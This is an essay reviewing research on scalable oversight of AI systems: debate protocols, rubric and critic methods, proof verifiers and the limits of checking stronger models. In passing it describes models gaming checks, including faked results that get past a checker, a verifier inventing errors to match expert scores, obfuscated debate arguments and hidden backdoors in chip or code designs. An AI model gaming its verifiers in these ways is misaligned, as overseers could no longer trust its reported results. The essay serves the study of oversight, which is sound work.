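Christiano accepted the point about arbitrary software but thought that delegation requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work. It may be extremely hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but a correct claim that it has one is usually easy to confirm. Leike relies on the same difference when he proposes that models point out bugs to human evaluators.

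This reply works better for finding faults than for certifying that none remain. One input that breaks a program proves it has a bug, but a thousand inputs that don't break it prove very little about how it handles other inputs. A reader asked Christiano what people should do once the AI stops reporting problems, since they would still need a reason to believe that nothing is wrong.

A meaningful chance of detecting faked results may not be enough for training either. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard task succeeds 30% of the time, while a faked result gets past the checker 50% of the time. If a pass gets a reward of 1 and everything else gets 0, faking averages 0.5 and honest work averages 0.3. A penalty of 1 for each detected fake would lower the average for faking to 0, below that for honest work. But the checker would then have to distinguish a fake from an honest failure.

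Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about whether some problems are unrecognizable even after someone points them out. Christiano asked for an example of such a security hole. Wentworth replied that people would rarely notice one, so not having seen any is weak evidence that none exist, and he suggested looking at a contest for obfuscated code. Christiano answered that he had looked at some results from an underhanded code contest, and that laypeople could recognize the tricks fairly quickly once someone pointed them out. He also suggested looking at cases where a test can settle the dispute. For example, someone who claims that software has a security hole can prove it by breaking in, even if nobody follows their reasoning.

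In a 2024 post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth argued that most of the goods in his house have flaws that buyers don't notice, so manufacturers have little reason to fix them. In the comments, he gave the example of a badly positioned chair and screen, which make his neck hurt only later, so it takes him some thought to work out why. Other readers objected that he was attacking the claim that checking is easy, when the claim at issue is that checking is easier than producing, as it is easier to tell that a chair is comfortable than to build one.

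The readers are right about the comparison, but supervision depends on whether the checking is good enough. Wentworth says people can't safely delegate if there is even one property that they need for survival and can't verify. His argument also applies to exact checkers. He imagines an AI giving him a mathematical proof that a particular fridge best serves his long-term values. Even if every step were valid, he couldn't tell whether the proof's assumptions described his values correctly.

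### When the AI's advantage is knowledge

The theory behind debate assumes that an AI system can compute more than its judge. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, think the AI's advantage is more likely to come from facts about the world that people haven't learned. They cite the extended Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a standard theoretical computer (possibly a quantum one) can efficiently simulate any machine that physics allows. Even a superhuman AI would then be unlikely to solve the hardest cases of the hardest problems in NP, let alone those in PSPACE. If an AI appears to solve such a problem, as AlphaFold does when it predicts protein structures, it has probably learned something about the cases that occur in nature.

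Suppose a model has learned from millions of patient records that two drugs are dangerous together. A doctor may not be able to confirm this by breaking the claim into simpler steps, because it doesn't follow from what the doctor already knows. Someone has to examine the records or run a trial. A guarantee about how much computation a judge can supervise doesn't provide that evidence.

The objection is weaker when the output comes with its own evidence. If a model finds a proof because it has learned what successful proofs look like, a proof checker can still confirm it. The argument from the Church–Turing thesis also allows computers a huge practical advantage over people, because an "efficient" computation in this theory can still take trillions of steps. A computer may finish that many in minutes, but a person could never finish them.

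Lechner and colleagues also ask what debaters can learn from a judge. In their model, the debaters answer a series of yes-or-no questions and argue about each answer. They see the judge's verdict but never the true answer. In one example, two opposing debaters who each play well by a standard measure can still get half the answers wrong, while debaters who cooperate get at most one wrong.

The results on unreliable judges matter more for the shared premise. In another example, cooperating debaters who face a judge that always follows its own rule make fewer than nine mistakes on average, however many questions they answer. If the judge departs from the rule in about 1,000 of 3,000 rounds, the expected number of mistakes is at least 1,500, no better than tossing a coin.

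More generally, let d be the largest number of mistakes that the best learner can be forced to make with a reliable judge. If the judge gives k wrong verdicts, the learner can be forced to make on the order of k × d mistakes. In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the answers themselves, k wrong labels add roughly k mistakes in the long run. Lechner and colleagues deliberately chose difficult examples and ran no experiments with language models, so real debates may be less fragile. But a checker that is right most of the time can still be too unreliable to learn from.

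### Checking proofs that language models write

Mathematics competition problems can test whether models can check work near the limit of what they can produce. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions in ordinary mathematical language. People with mathematical training graded 1,860 steps in 200 of these solutions. They marked a step wrong if it contained an error, lacked justification or depended on an earlier mistake.

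When GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked their own solutions, they judged a larger share of the steps correctly than they had written correctly on all but a few problems. Pandit and colleagues conclude, with some optimism, that a verifier may not need to be as powerful as the model it checks.

However, a model that calls every step correct would score exactly the same on checking as on writing, so any ability to spot mistakes is enough to beat that baseline. A better measure is balanced accuracy, the average of the share of good work that a model accepts and the share of bad work that it rejects. Calling everything correct scores 50%. These are the results when models checked the solutions of all three writers:

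| Verifier | Individual steps | Whole solutions | Finding the first error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.5% | 89.7% | 70.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.4% | 85.7% | 52.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 70.6% | 78.2% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.2% | 58.9% | 52.4% |

The published scores imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 14% of the wrong ones. It would have agreed with the human graders on roughly 63% of all steps, which is more than the 58% that the three writers got right. A verifier can therefore score higher than the writers on this comparison while missing most of their mistakes.

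The weaker verifiers mostly failed in this way. The verifiers' ranking roughly followed their ability to solve hard mathematics, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that checking may require some ability to solve problems. This is somewhat at odds with the round-trip experiment, but the tasks differ. Pythia-1B learned one mechanical test from labeled examples, while these verifiers had to notice gaps in unfamiliar arguments. For example, an open model with 36 billion parameters accepted a step in which Gemini 2.5 Pro made a general claim but proved it for only one input.

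Mistakes by Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three writers, were the easiest to catch. This is a bad sign for superhuman tasks, because as the producer improves, its errors may become harder to find. Longer reasoning raised GPT-OSS-120B's score on a stricter version of balanced accuracy from 61.5 to 74.6. But taking a majority vote over several attempts made little difference when GPT-OSS-20B reasoned briefly.

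Human checking wasn't quick either. Grading and reviewing took more than 500 hours, or over two and a half hours per solution, even though the graders could refer to the official solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro took up to 15 minutes to write a solution. The models date from 2025 and newer ones should do better, but the graders still had to understand every step, so the benchmark can't measure how well a verifier works on solutions that no human can follow.

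### Recognizing and recalling facts

Lechner and colleagues emphasize learned facts, so it matters whether a model can check a fact it can't recall. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) distinguishes this ability from the computational advantage of checking, as with a round trip, and from an aesthetic advantage, as when readers recognize great writing they could never produce.

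Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a nonexistent disease, and trained models from four families on ten paraphrases of each. At every stage, they tested whether a model could recall the fact and whether it would accept the right answer and reject a wrong one. Models consistently learned to check before they learned to recall. With enough training, the gap between the two abilities usually narrowed as both approached their limit. Training the models on unrelated facts afterward made recall collapse, while checking declined more slowly, so the gap widened again.

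They looked for the same pattern in leading models, using events from 2002 to 2024. GPT-5.4 gave the correct final score for basketball games from around 2013 about 50% of the time. When asked to check a score, it accepted correct ones 80% of the time and rejected wrong ones 88% of the time, for an average of 84%. Guessing gets half the checking questions right but almost no exact scores, so the raw percentages make the difference look larger than it is. On a scale where guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1, GPT-5.4 scores about 0.68 for checking and 0.5 for recall.

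The advantage of checking over recall disappears when a fact is reported very widely or very little. Models often know widely reported facts, such as recent stock market prices, well enough to both recall and check them. If a model has seen too little about an event, it can do neither. Models never became good at both recalling and checking winning lottery numbers, which few sources keep discussing. More reasoning didn't close the gap between recall and checking for any of the facts.

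The experiments also revealed a failure specific to checking. When Davidson and colleagues replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. Leading models made a similar mistake with music charts. They rejected a random top-ten song more often than a song that had held the same position a week earlier or later. In another comparison, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were both wrong about the same market data more than twice as often as expected by chance, so a second model is a weaker safeguard than its accuracy suggests.

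These were simple facts, and Davidson and colleagues didn't let the models search for evidence. A model with web access could look up a basketball score. But if a superhuman AI discovers something that appears in no source, a verifier that hasn't encountered it is in the same position as a model asked about an obscure lottery draw.

### Sorting tasks by the evidence a verifier could use

A formal proof is a certificate, which a checker can test without repeating the search that produced it. Pandit and colleagues use the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers, as an example of something hard to verify, because somebody would have to check every step of a written proof. With a formal proof, the checker would do that work. Mathematicians have known since 1859 what they want to prove, so they could write the specification without the AI's help. The argument that oversight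 becomes easier is right for a proof of this kind, even if nobody understands how the AI found the proof.

Supervisors can test a chip layout by experiment. Simulations give early estimates of its speed and power use, and engineers can manufacture a prototype to measure both. Supervisors can reward a layout for running faster without understanding why it does, which again favors the argument that oversight becomes easier. Security is harder to check. Suppose the layout contains a hidden circuit that leaks encryption keys after receiving one particular 64-bit sequence. Trying every sequence at a billion per second would take about 585 years. Supervisors would instead need a proof or an inspection to show that no such circuit exists, so the difficulty moves to writing the specification and inspecting the design.

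Suppose instead that an AI system proposes a ten-year policy to reduce poverty in a region. People can eventually see what happened, but they can't rerun the decade without the policy to find out what caused it. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, but the region can follow only one. Trainers would need a substitute measure, such as employment after one year, and somebody would have to judge how well that measure predicts the result they want. A reader of Wentworth's 2024 post listed technologies that looked promising and later failed, including hydrogenated vegetable oil, and noted that the problems sometimes took decades to appear. Past policies can help test a judge's forecasts, but for a new policy, the argument that the difficulty only moves elsewhere is stronger.

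A philosophical argument may never produce an outcome that shows whether it is right. A proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the premises, but someone has to decide whether the premises are true and whether the formal version preserves their meaning. Even so, checking can be much easier than producing in philosophy. In 1963, Edmund Gettier used two short counterexamples to challenge the view that knowledge is justified true belief, and many philosophers who hadn't thought of them found them convincing. A counterexample can show that a theory is wrong, but failing to find one doesn't show that it is right. If a superhuman AI offered a complete theory of knowledge, a rubric could list the known objections, but a judge would still have to decide whether the theory answered them well. This case gives the most support to the argument that verifiers and rubrics move the difficulty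 without removing it.

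## Using AI assistance to write, criticise and check specifications

A judge may need help deciding whether a theory of knowledge answers its critics, and the person writing the rubric may need help too. In recursive reward modeling, amplification and debate, AI systems help to evaluate an output, but they can also help with the specification and the verifier. Researchers have used models to split vague criteria into precise ones, search for the criterion an answer fails, and check whether a judge's complaints are true.

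### Splitting broad criteria

A criterion that every answer meets can't help a judge choose between them. Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, built a method on this observation, called recursive rubric decomposition:

1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro each write four answers to a prompt.
2. A language model reads the prompt and the eight answers, then proposes a first rubric.
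3. If more than two of the answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into narrower ones.
4. One filter discards any criterion that favors answers from a weaker model, Llama 3 8B, over answers from GPT-4o. Another discards criteria that largely repeat existing ones.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the filters have rejected about 15 proposals.
6. A formula sets the weights so that criteria whose verdicts usually agree don't count several times over.

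Shen and colleagues compare this to medical diagnosis. A blood test that shows inflammation could mean an infection, an autoimmune disease or cancer, so the doctor orders narrower tests. If two tests both measure inflammation, the doctor shouldn't count them as independent evidence.

The reason for the weights is mathematical. Suppose each criterion favors the better of two answers on average, but with some noise. The chance that the whole rubric picks the worse answer is then at most e^(−Q/2), where

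Q = (weighted sum of the criteria's signals)² ÷ (variance of their weighted noise)

If m criteria are equally informative and equally weighted, and the noise in any two has correlation c, then Q is m/(1 + (m − 1)c) times its value for one criterion. Ten criteria with independent noise therefore multiply Q by ten. With a correlation of 0.5, ten criteria multiply it by about 1.8 and twenty by about 1.9, so extending a rubric beyond ten criteria adds almost nothing unless the new ones measure something different.

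On JudgeBench, which tests correctness, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. These are the percentages of pairs on which GPT-4o chose the better answer, with the human preferences in the PPE benchmark for comparison:

| Rubric | JudgeBench | PPE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.6 | 67.1 |
| Written from the prompt alone | 42.9 | 55.2 |
| Written with sample answers in view | 66.8 | 64.7 |
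| Refined with the method from *Chasing the Tail* | 67.6 | 66.4 |
| Recursive decomposition, equal weights | 70.0 | 71.2 |
| Recursive decomposition, weights adjusted for correlation | 73.3 | 73.7 |

With the rubric written from the prompt alone, GPT-4o scored almost 13 points lower on JudgeBench, which put it below the 50% expected from guessing, and Llama 3.1 405B scored about 16 points lower. Shen and colleagues suggest that generic criteria add noise or distract the judge. However, the judges in *RubricBench* did slightly better with rubrics they wrote themselves than with none.

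Much of the improvement from recursive decomposition depended on Gemini's answers. When GPT-4o supplied all the samples, the best score on JudgeBench fell from 73.3% to 62.3%. Gemini 2.5 Pro is the more capable model, so its samples may often have contained the right answer, which a rubric could then require. The filter in step 4 also relies on knowing which of two models is better. As with *Chasing the Tail*, that is a problem for whoever is training the most capable model. Still, 62.3% is nearly seven points above the score with no rubric, so decomposition seems to help even without a stronger model.

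Shen and colleagues also used the rubrics to train Qwen3-4B and Llama 3.1 8B on 4,000 real chatbot prompts. The reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen and 60% for Llama, compared with 10–20% for earlier rubric methods. These percentages are hard to compare because each method measured the reward with its own rubrics. Narrow criteria are harder to meet at first, and a low starting reward makes the percentage increase larger. For example, a rise from 0.2 to 0.5 is 150%, while one from 0.6 to 0.7 is 17%.

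Scores on separate benchmarks are better evidence. On HealthBench-Hard, the Qwen model gained 16.0 points for following instructions, 12.5 for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy. Completeness improved more than accuracy, which fits rubrics' tendency to reward answers for including more. But accuracy still rose, whereas it fell in Mahmoud and colleagues' medical experiment.

### Searching for the criterion an answer fails

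Instead of writing a longer list, a developer can train a critic to find what is wrong with a particular answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, credit Saunders and colleagues with showing in 2022 that model-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their own answers were also harder to criticize. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT helped people find bugs in code. Such critics sometimes report problems that don't exist. According to Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, CriticGPT improved the work of individual reviewers, but a reviewer and the model together did no better than the model alone.

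Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, deal with invented problems by rewarding a critic only if an external validator confirms its complaint. They count an output as correct only if it meets every relevant criterion. Write R(output, c) as 1 if the output meets criterion c and 0 if it doesn't. The output is then correct if the smallest value of R over all the criteria is 1. A single failed criterion settles the matter, so nobody has to check the rest if a critic can find that one. The training goal is

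maximize over generators, minimize over critics: the average of R(output, criterion the critic chooses)

In the main experiment, the generator writes ten short biographies of a person. The critic reads each one and proposes four claims that are likely to be wrong, such as a date in Michael Jackson's career. The validator checks whether each claim appears in the biography and whether Wikipedia supports it. The generator then learns from pairs of biographies, one that passed and one that failed, while the critic learns to propose claims that turn out to be wrong. Because both models keep training, the critic can adapt as the generator's mistakes change, which a fixed rubric can't do.

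These are the results for Qwen3-8B writing eight sentences about each of 50 people who weren't in the training set:

| Training method | Correct facts | Wrong facts | Factual precision | Validator calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 65.3% | None |
| Preference reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 72.3% | None |
| Checking every fact | 25.1 | 3.8 | 86.7% | 438,949 |
| RLAC | 24.3 | 3.0 | 88.9% | 76,800 |

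RLAC was slightly more accurate than checking every fact and used less than a fifth of the validator calls. For programs, which nobody can test on every input, Wu and colleagues report average scores of 53.2 and 56.6 for two versions of a 7-billion-parameter model. Both beat earlier methods while using 9% of the training data.

The method reduces the number of checks needed but still depends on an accurate validator. The method also limits what the critic learns to look for. A biography can have perfect factual precision without mentioning why the person is famous, but a critic that pointed out the omission would get no reward, because this validator confirms only errors in claims the biography makes. The critic may also miss errors often. If it finds an output's only flaw a quarter of the time, the output still passes three times out of four.

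#### The critic proposed in 2018

In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed a critic that would look at the list of criteria and name what was missing, while RLAC's critic looks at an answer. For a fantasy novel, the 2018 critic could point out before the writing began that no assistant was checking originality. A critic like RLAC's would need a manuscript first, and might then object that chapter three copies the plot of an existing book.

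The objection that chapter three copies another book is easier to confirm, since somebody can compare the two books. But confirming the copying doesn't show that it matters. RLAC takes the set of relevant criteria as given and searches within it, whereas the 2018 proposal was meant to find criteria the set lacked. A developer could combine the two by turning confirmed objections into new criteria, although a person would still have to decide which ones to add to the rubric.

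The critics also differ in ability. The 2018 critic came from a simpler task, while RLAC's critic and generator start as copies of the same model. The generator is therefore less likely to outclass RLAC's critic, but the critic is more likely to miss the same errors the generator does.

### Checking the judge's reasons

A new mathematical argument written in ordinary language can't be checked against a reference the way a date can be checked against Wikipedia. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge such arguments, then trained another model to check the first model's judgements.

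Mathematicians first scored model-written proofs of competition problems. A complete proof got 1, one with minor errors 0.5, and one with a fatal flaw 0. The verifier learned to list the faults in a proof and then score it, earning more reward the closer its score was to the expert's. But it could get full reward even if the faults it listed weren't real. If a proof had a small gap in its fourth step, the verifier could invent a mistake in the second step, give the proof 0.5 and match the expert's score.

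To prevent this, mathematicians also graded the verifier's analyses, and Shao and colleagues trained a "meta-verifier" to reproduce those grades. The verifier's reward, as long as it followed the required format, became

reward = (1 − |its score − the expert's score|) × the meta-verifier's grade

An analysis that gives the right score but gets a meta-verifier grade of 0 for an invented mistake now receives no reward. The average grade for analyses of held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores stayed equally accurate. However, the meta-verifier gave those grades, and the verifier had been trained to get high grades from it, so some of the improvement could come from analyses that get higher grades without being better.

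The model that writes proofs also has to assess its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a score for the self-assessment. If a proof is fatally flawed, the model gets 0.24 out of a possible 1 for describing the flaws accurately and nothing for claiming that the proof is correct. Before this training, the model tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found mistakes.

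#### Replacing the human labels

As the proofs improved, their errors became harder for people to find. Shao and colleagues first gave human graders several of the verifier's analyses as hints. In the last two rounds of training, they automated the labeling completely. The verifier analyzed each proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirmed the faults reported in enough of the analyses, the proof got a low score. If no analysis found a legitimate fault, the proof got a score of 1. Shao and colleagues discarded the unclear cases or sent them to experts.

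This relies on a point Christiano and Leike emphasized, that confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one. Repeating the analysis can make up for a verifier that often misses mistakes. If each analysis has an independent 10% chance of finding a given error, 64 analyses have a 99.9% chance of finding it. But if the verifier doesn't recognize that type of error at all, repetition won't help, and the flawed proof enters the training data labeled as correct.

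In spot checks, the automatic labels agreed well with expert judgment. Experts also graded the final model's best proofs, which solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition in which the best human score was 90. This is good evidence that the whole system improved mathematical reasoning but, as with *Hard2Verify*, the evidence covers only proofs that people can follow.

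### Debate as a way to label answers

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) observe in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* that DeepSeekMath-V2 resembles a debate, because one model criticizes a proof and another criticizes the criticism. Elasky and colleagues tested a simpler version that needs no training. A proposer answers a question and argues for its answer, and a critic agrees or disagrees and explains why. A weaker model then judges whether the answer is correct, and its verdict could serve as a reward.

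They compared this with "consultancy", in which the judge hears only from the proposer. The questions were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, all with answers that a program could check. The table shows the change in the judge's macro-F1, which gives equal weight to identifying correct and incorrect answers. It also shows the share of correct verdicts in which the judge worked something out for itself instead of relying on what the debaters said.

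| Debater and judge | Task | Change in macro-F1 with debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-OSS-120B and GPT-OSS-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

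Debate clearly helped the first three pairs, though the gain for the first fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. The changes for the other two pairs were too small to distinguish from chance. Where debate helped, the rate at which judges accepted incorrect answers fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. These errors are the most harmful in a reward because they teach a model to repeat bad work.

#### When a critic helps

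Elasky and colleagues found two conditions that only the successful pairs met. The critic has to be better at recognizing correct answers than the judge is without a critique. With GPT-OSS, the critic was slightly worse than the judge, and with the smaller Qwen pair it was only 0.7 points better, so the judge had almost nothing to gain from the critiques. The judge also has to treat the critic's objection as a claim to check. When GPT-OSS-20B saw a critic's argument, it mostly stopped checking and summarized what each side had said.

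Both conditions failed for the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show how much each matters alone, and five pairs is a very small sample. But in every pair, the debater was better at checking answers than at producing them, so that advantage alone can't explain why debate helped only some pairs. The judge's own ability to solve the problems didn't predict the outcome either, since Gemini 3 Flash solved only 12.5% of the logic puzzles unaided and still benefited. An assistant that is better at checking answers than at producing them is therefore no use to a judge that can already check them just as well.

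Rebuttals made no measurable difference. For the three successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict 94–99% of the time whether they read the whole debate or just the opening statements. After reading the critic's opening, they came within three points of the critic's own macro-F1, which left little for another round to add. This makes sense for these tasks, because when a critic gives an input that breaks a program, a judge can settle the matter by working through that input. A dispute about a research plan might need more rounds. Elasky and colleagues point out that rebuttals could still be useful in training, which they didn't test.

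A judge that mostly adopts the critic's view is only as reliable as the critic. No debater in this experiment had to defend an answer it believed was wrong, so the results provide little evidence about a critic that tries to mislead the judge.

The debates also helped check specifications. On another programming benchmark, BigCodeBench, the debaters' arguments exposed cases where the tests didn't match the task description, and Elasky and colleagues used them to build a corrected version. A developer would want a similar check before using a test suite as a reward.

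### When splitting a task loses its purpose

The judges in these debates always knew what they had to decide, such as whether a program was correct. When a model breaks a task into parts, it can become unclear what has to be decided. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini split questions into about nine subtasks on average. The model answered the subtasks it was confident about, people recruited online answered the rest, and the model combined the results.

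On questions where GPT-5-mini had been least confident, the method raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points in reading comprehension and by 10 in factual search. It made no difference on any of three datasets about detecting deception. Xu and colleagues found that the model had split the topic of a conversation into subtasks, instead of splitting the question people had to answer about it. If an AI assistant gave gardening advice, for example, the subtasks were all about gardening and not about whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously, so answering them correctly couldn't show whether it was.

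The deception result comes from very few questions, probably about six per dataset, judging by how Xu and colleagues chose them. The participants weren't experts, and another model might have split the tasks better. But the examples show a failure that could easily occur in a rubric. A model asked to write criteria for the gardening conversation could list correct planting dates and suitable soil, and splitting those criteria further would only add more detail about gardening.

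Shi and colleagues tried to fix this in a larger follow-up published in October 2026. The assisting model, Gemini, now had to state the overall goal and explain how each subtask served it. Across 3,957 safety-related questions, groups of three people were right 62.5% of the time without help and 64.5% with the new method. Their accuracy rose by 11.5 percentage points on the questions Gemini got right by itself, but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on those it got wrong.

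People were therefore less likely to catch the model's mistakes, even though their overall accuracy rose slightly. The interface may partly explain this. On one dataset, the model had already filled in 96% of the subtasks, so people mostly reviewed its answers. It is also unclear whether the assistance caused the change, because different people took part in each condition and the records don't show whether Shi and colleagues assigned them at random.

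If this effect is real, it is a serious problem for AI-assisted specification writing, where the person's job is to notice what the model missed. Shi and colleagues think it is better to show people evidence without the model's verdict, which worked in earlier research on fact-checking. For a sorting function, an assistant could show that returning an empty list would satisfy the specification, instead of reporting that the specification looks complete. The reviewer would then have a specific result to accept or reject.

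### Overseers that fall behind

Assistance also becomes less effective as the overseen system grows more capable relative to its overseer. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, by Engels and colleagues (2025), models oversight as a game between a weaker and a stronger AI system, each with an Elo rating like a chess player's. A system's skill at a particular game rises with its general ability, except at the low end, where it is too weak to play the game properly, and at the high end, where more ability no longer helps.

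Engels and colleagues fitted these curves to four games and used them to study a chain of oversight. In the chain, a trusted model oversees a stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next, much as each agent helps to evaluate its successor in recursive reward modeling. With a gap of 400 Elo points in general ability, they estimate these chances of success:

| Game | Estimated success |
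|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia, a game of hidden roles | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

The rates fall further when the overseen system is stronger. They are estimates from a model of the games and don't give the chance of controlling a real system, so the differences between the games matter more than the rates themselves. Debate did far better than the backdoor game, and a specification that must exclude every hidden fault in a program looks more like the backdoor game than like debate.

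### What debate theory guarantees

A debater can sometimes defend a false claim against an equally able opponent. Suppose Alice splits the claim into many sub-claims, only one of which is false. If neither she nor her opponent, Bob, can feasibly work out which one, Bob can't refute her, even if he knows that her conclusion is wrong. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras addressed it by having Bob estimate how likely each sub-claim is to be true, rather than pick out the false one. Their protocol works if the conclusion doesn't depend too heavily on small errors in the sub-claims.

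Li and colleagues found a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob can either dispute one of Alice's sub-claims or win by showing that her argument is too sensitive to errors. Suppose they agree that a statistical assumption is justified if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice claims that 66 do. If the assumption isn't justified, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 claims are false. If Bob checks one of the 66 at random, he has a better than one in four chance of finding a false claim. But if Alice claims only 50 such papers, a single error could overturn the result, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it.

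Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is 4 when Alice claims two thirds of the papers. If a debate goes through d levels of sub-claims, Bob's chance of reaching a false one that a person can judge is at least

1 ÷ ρ^d

With ρ = 4 and three levels, the chance of success in a single attempt is one in 64. About 290 attempts would give a 99% chance of succeeding at least once. Checking everything could require judging 99³ final claims, or nearly a million.

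Alice can always win by arguing honestly if her original claim is true. Otherwise, Bob can win with near certainty by following the protocol enough times. Honesty is therefore each debater's best strategy on every question, whatever the other does. The 2025 protocol guaranteed honest results only on average over many questions, and Bob's winning strategy could depend on Alice's in complicated ways.

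The guarantee assumes that people can tell whether a set of sub-claims settles the original claim, and that their verdicts on the final sub-claims are correct. Lechner and colleagues' results show how much can go wrong when judges are unreliable. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do substantially better than theirs if it uses human verdicts without any information about how people reach them.

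Their measure also shows why long specifications are hard to check. If a program must meet 100 requirements, failing one makes it unacceptable, so ρ is 100. If it fails only one, someone who picks requirements at random has a one in 100 chance of finding the failure on each try. A trained critic like RLAC's could do much better by learning where programs tend to fail, but the theory doesn't guarantee that it will.
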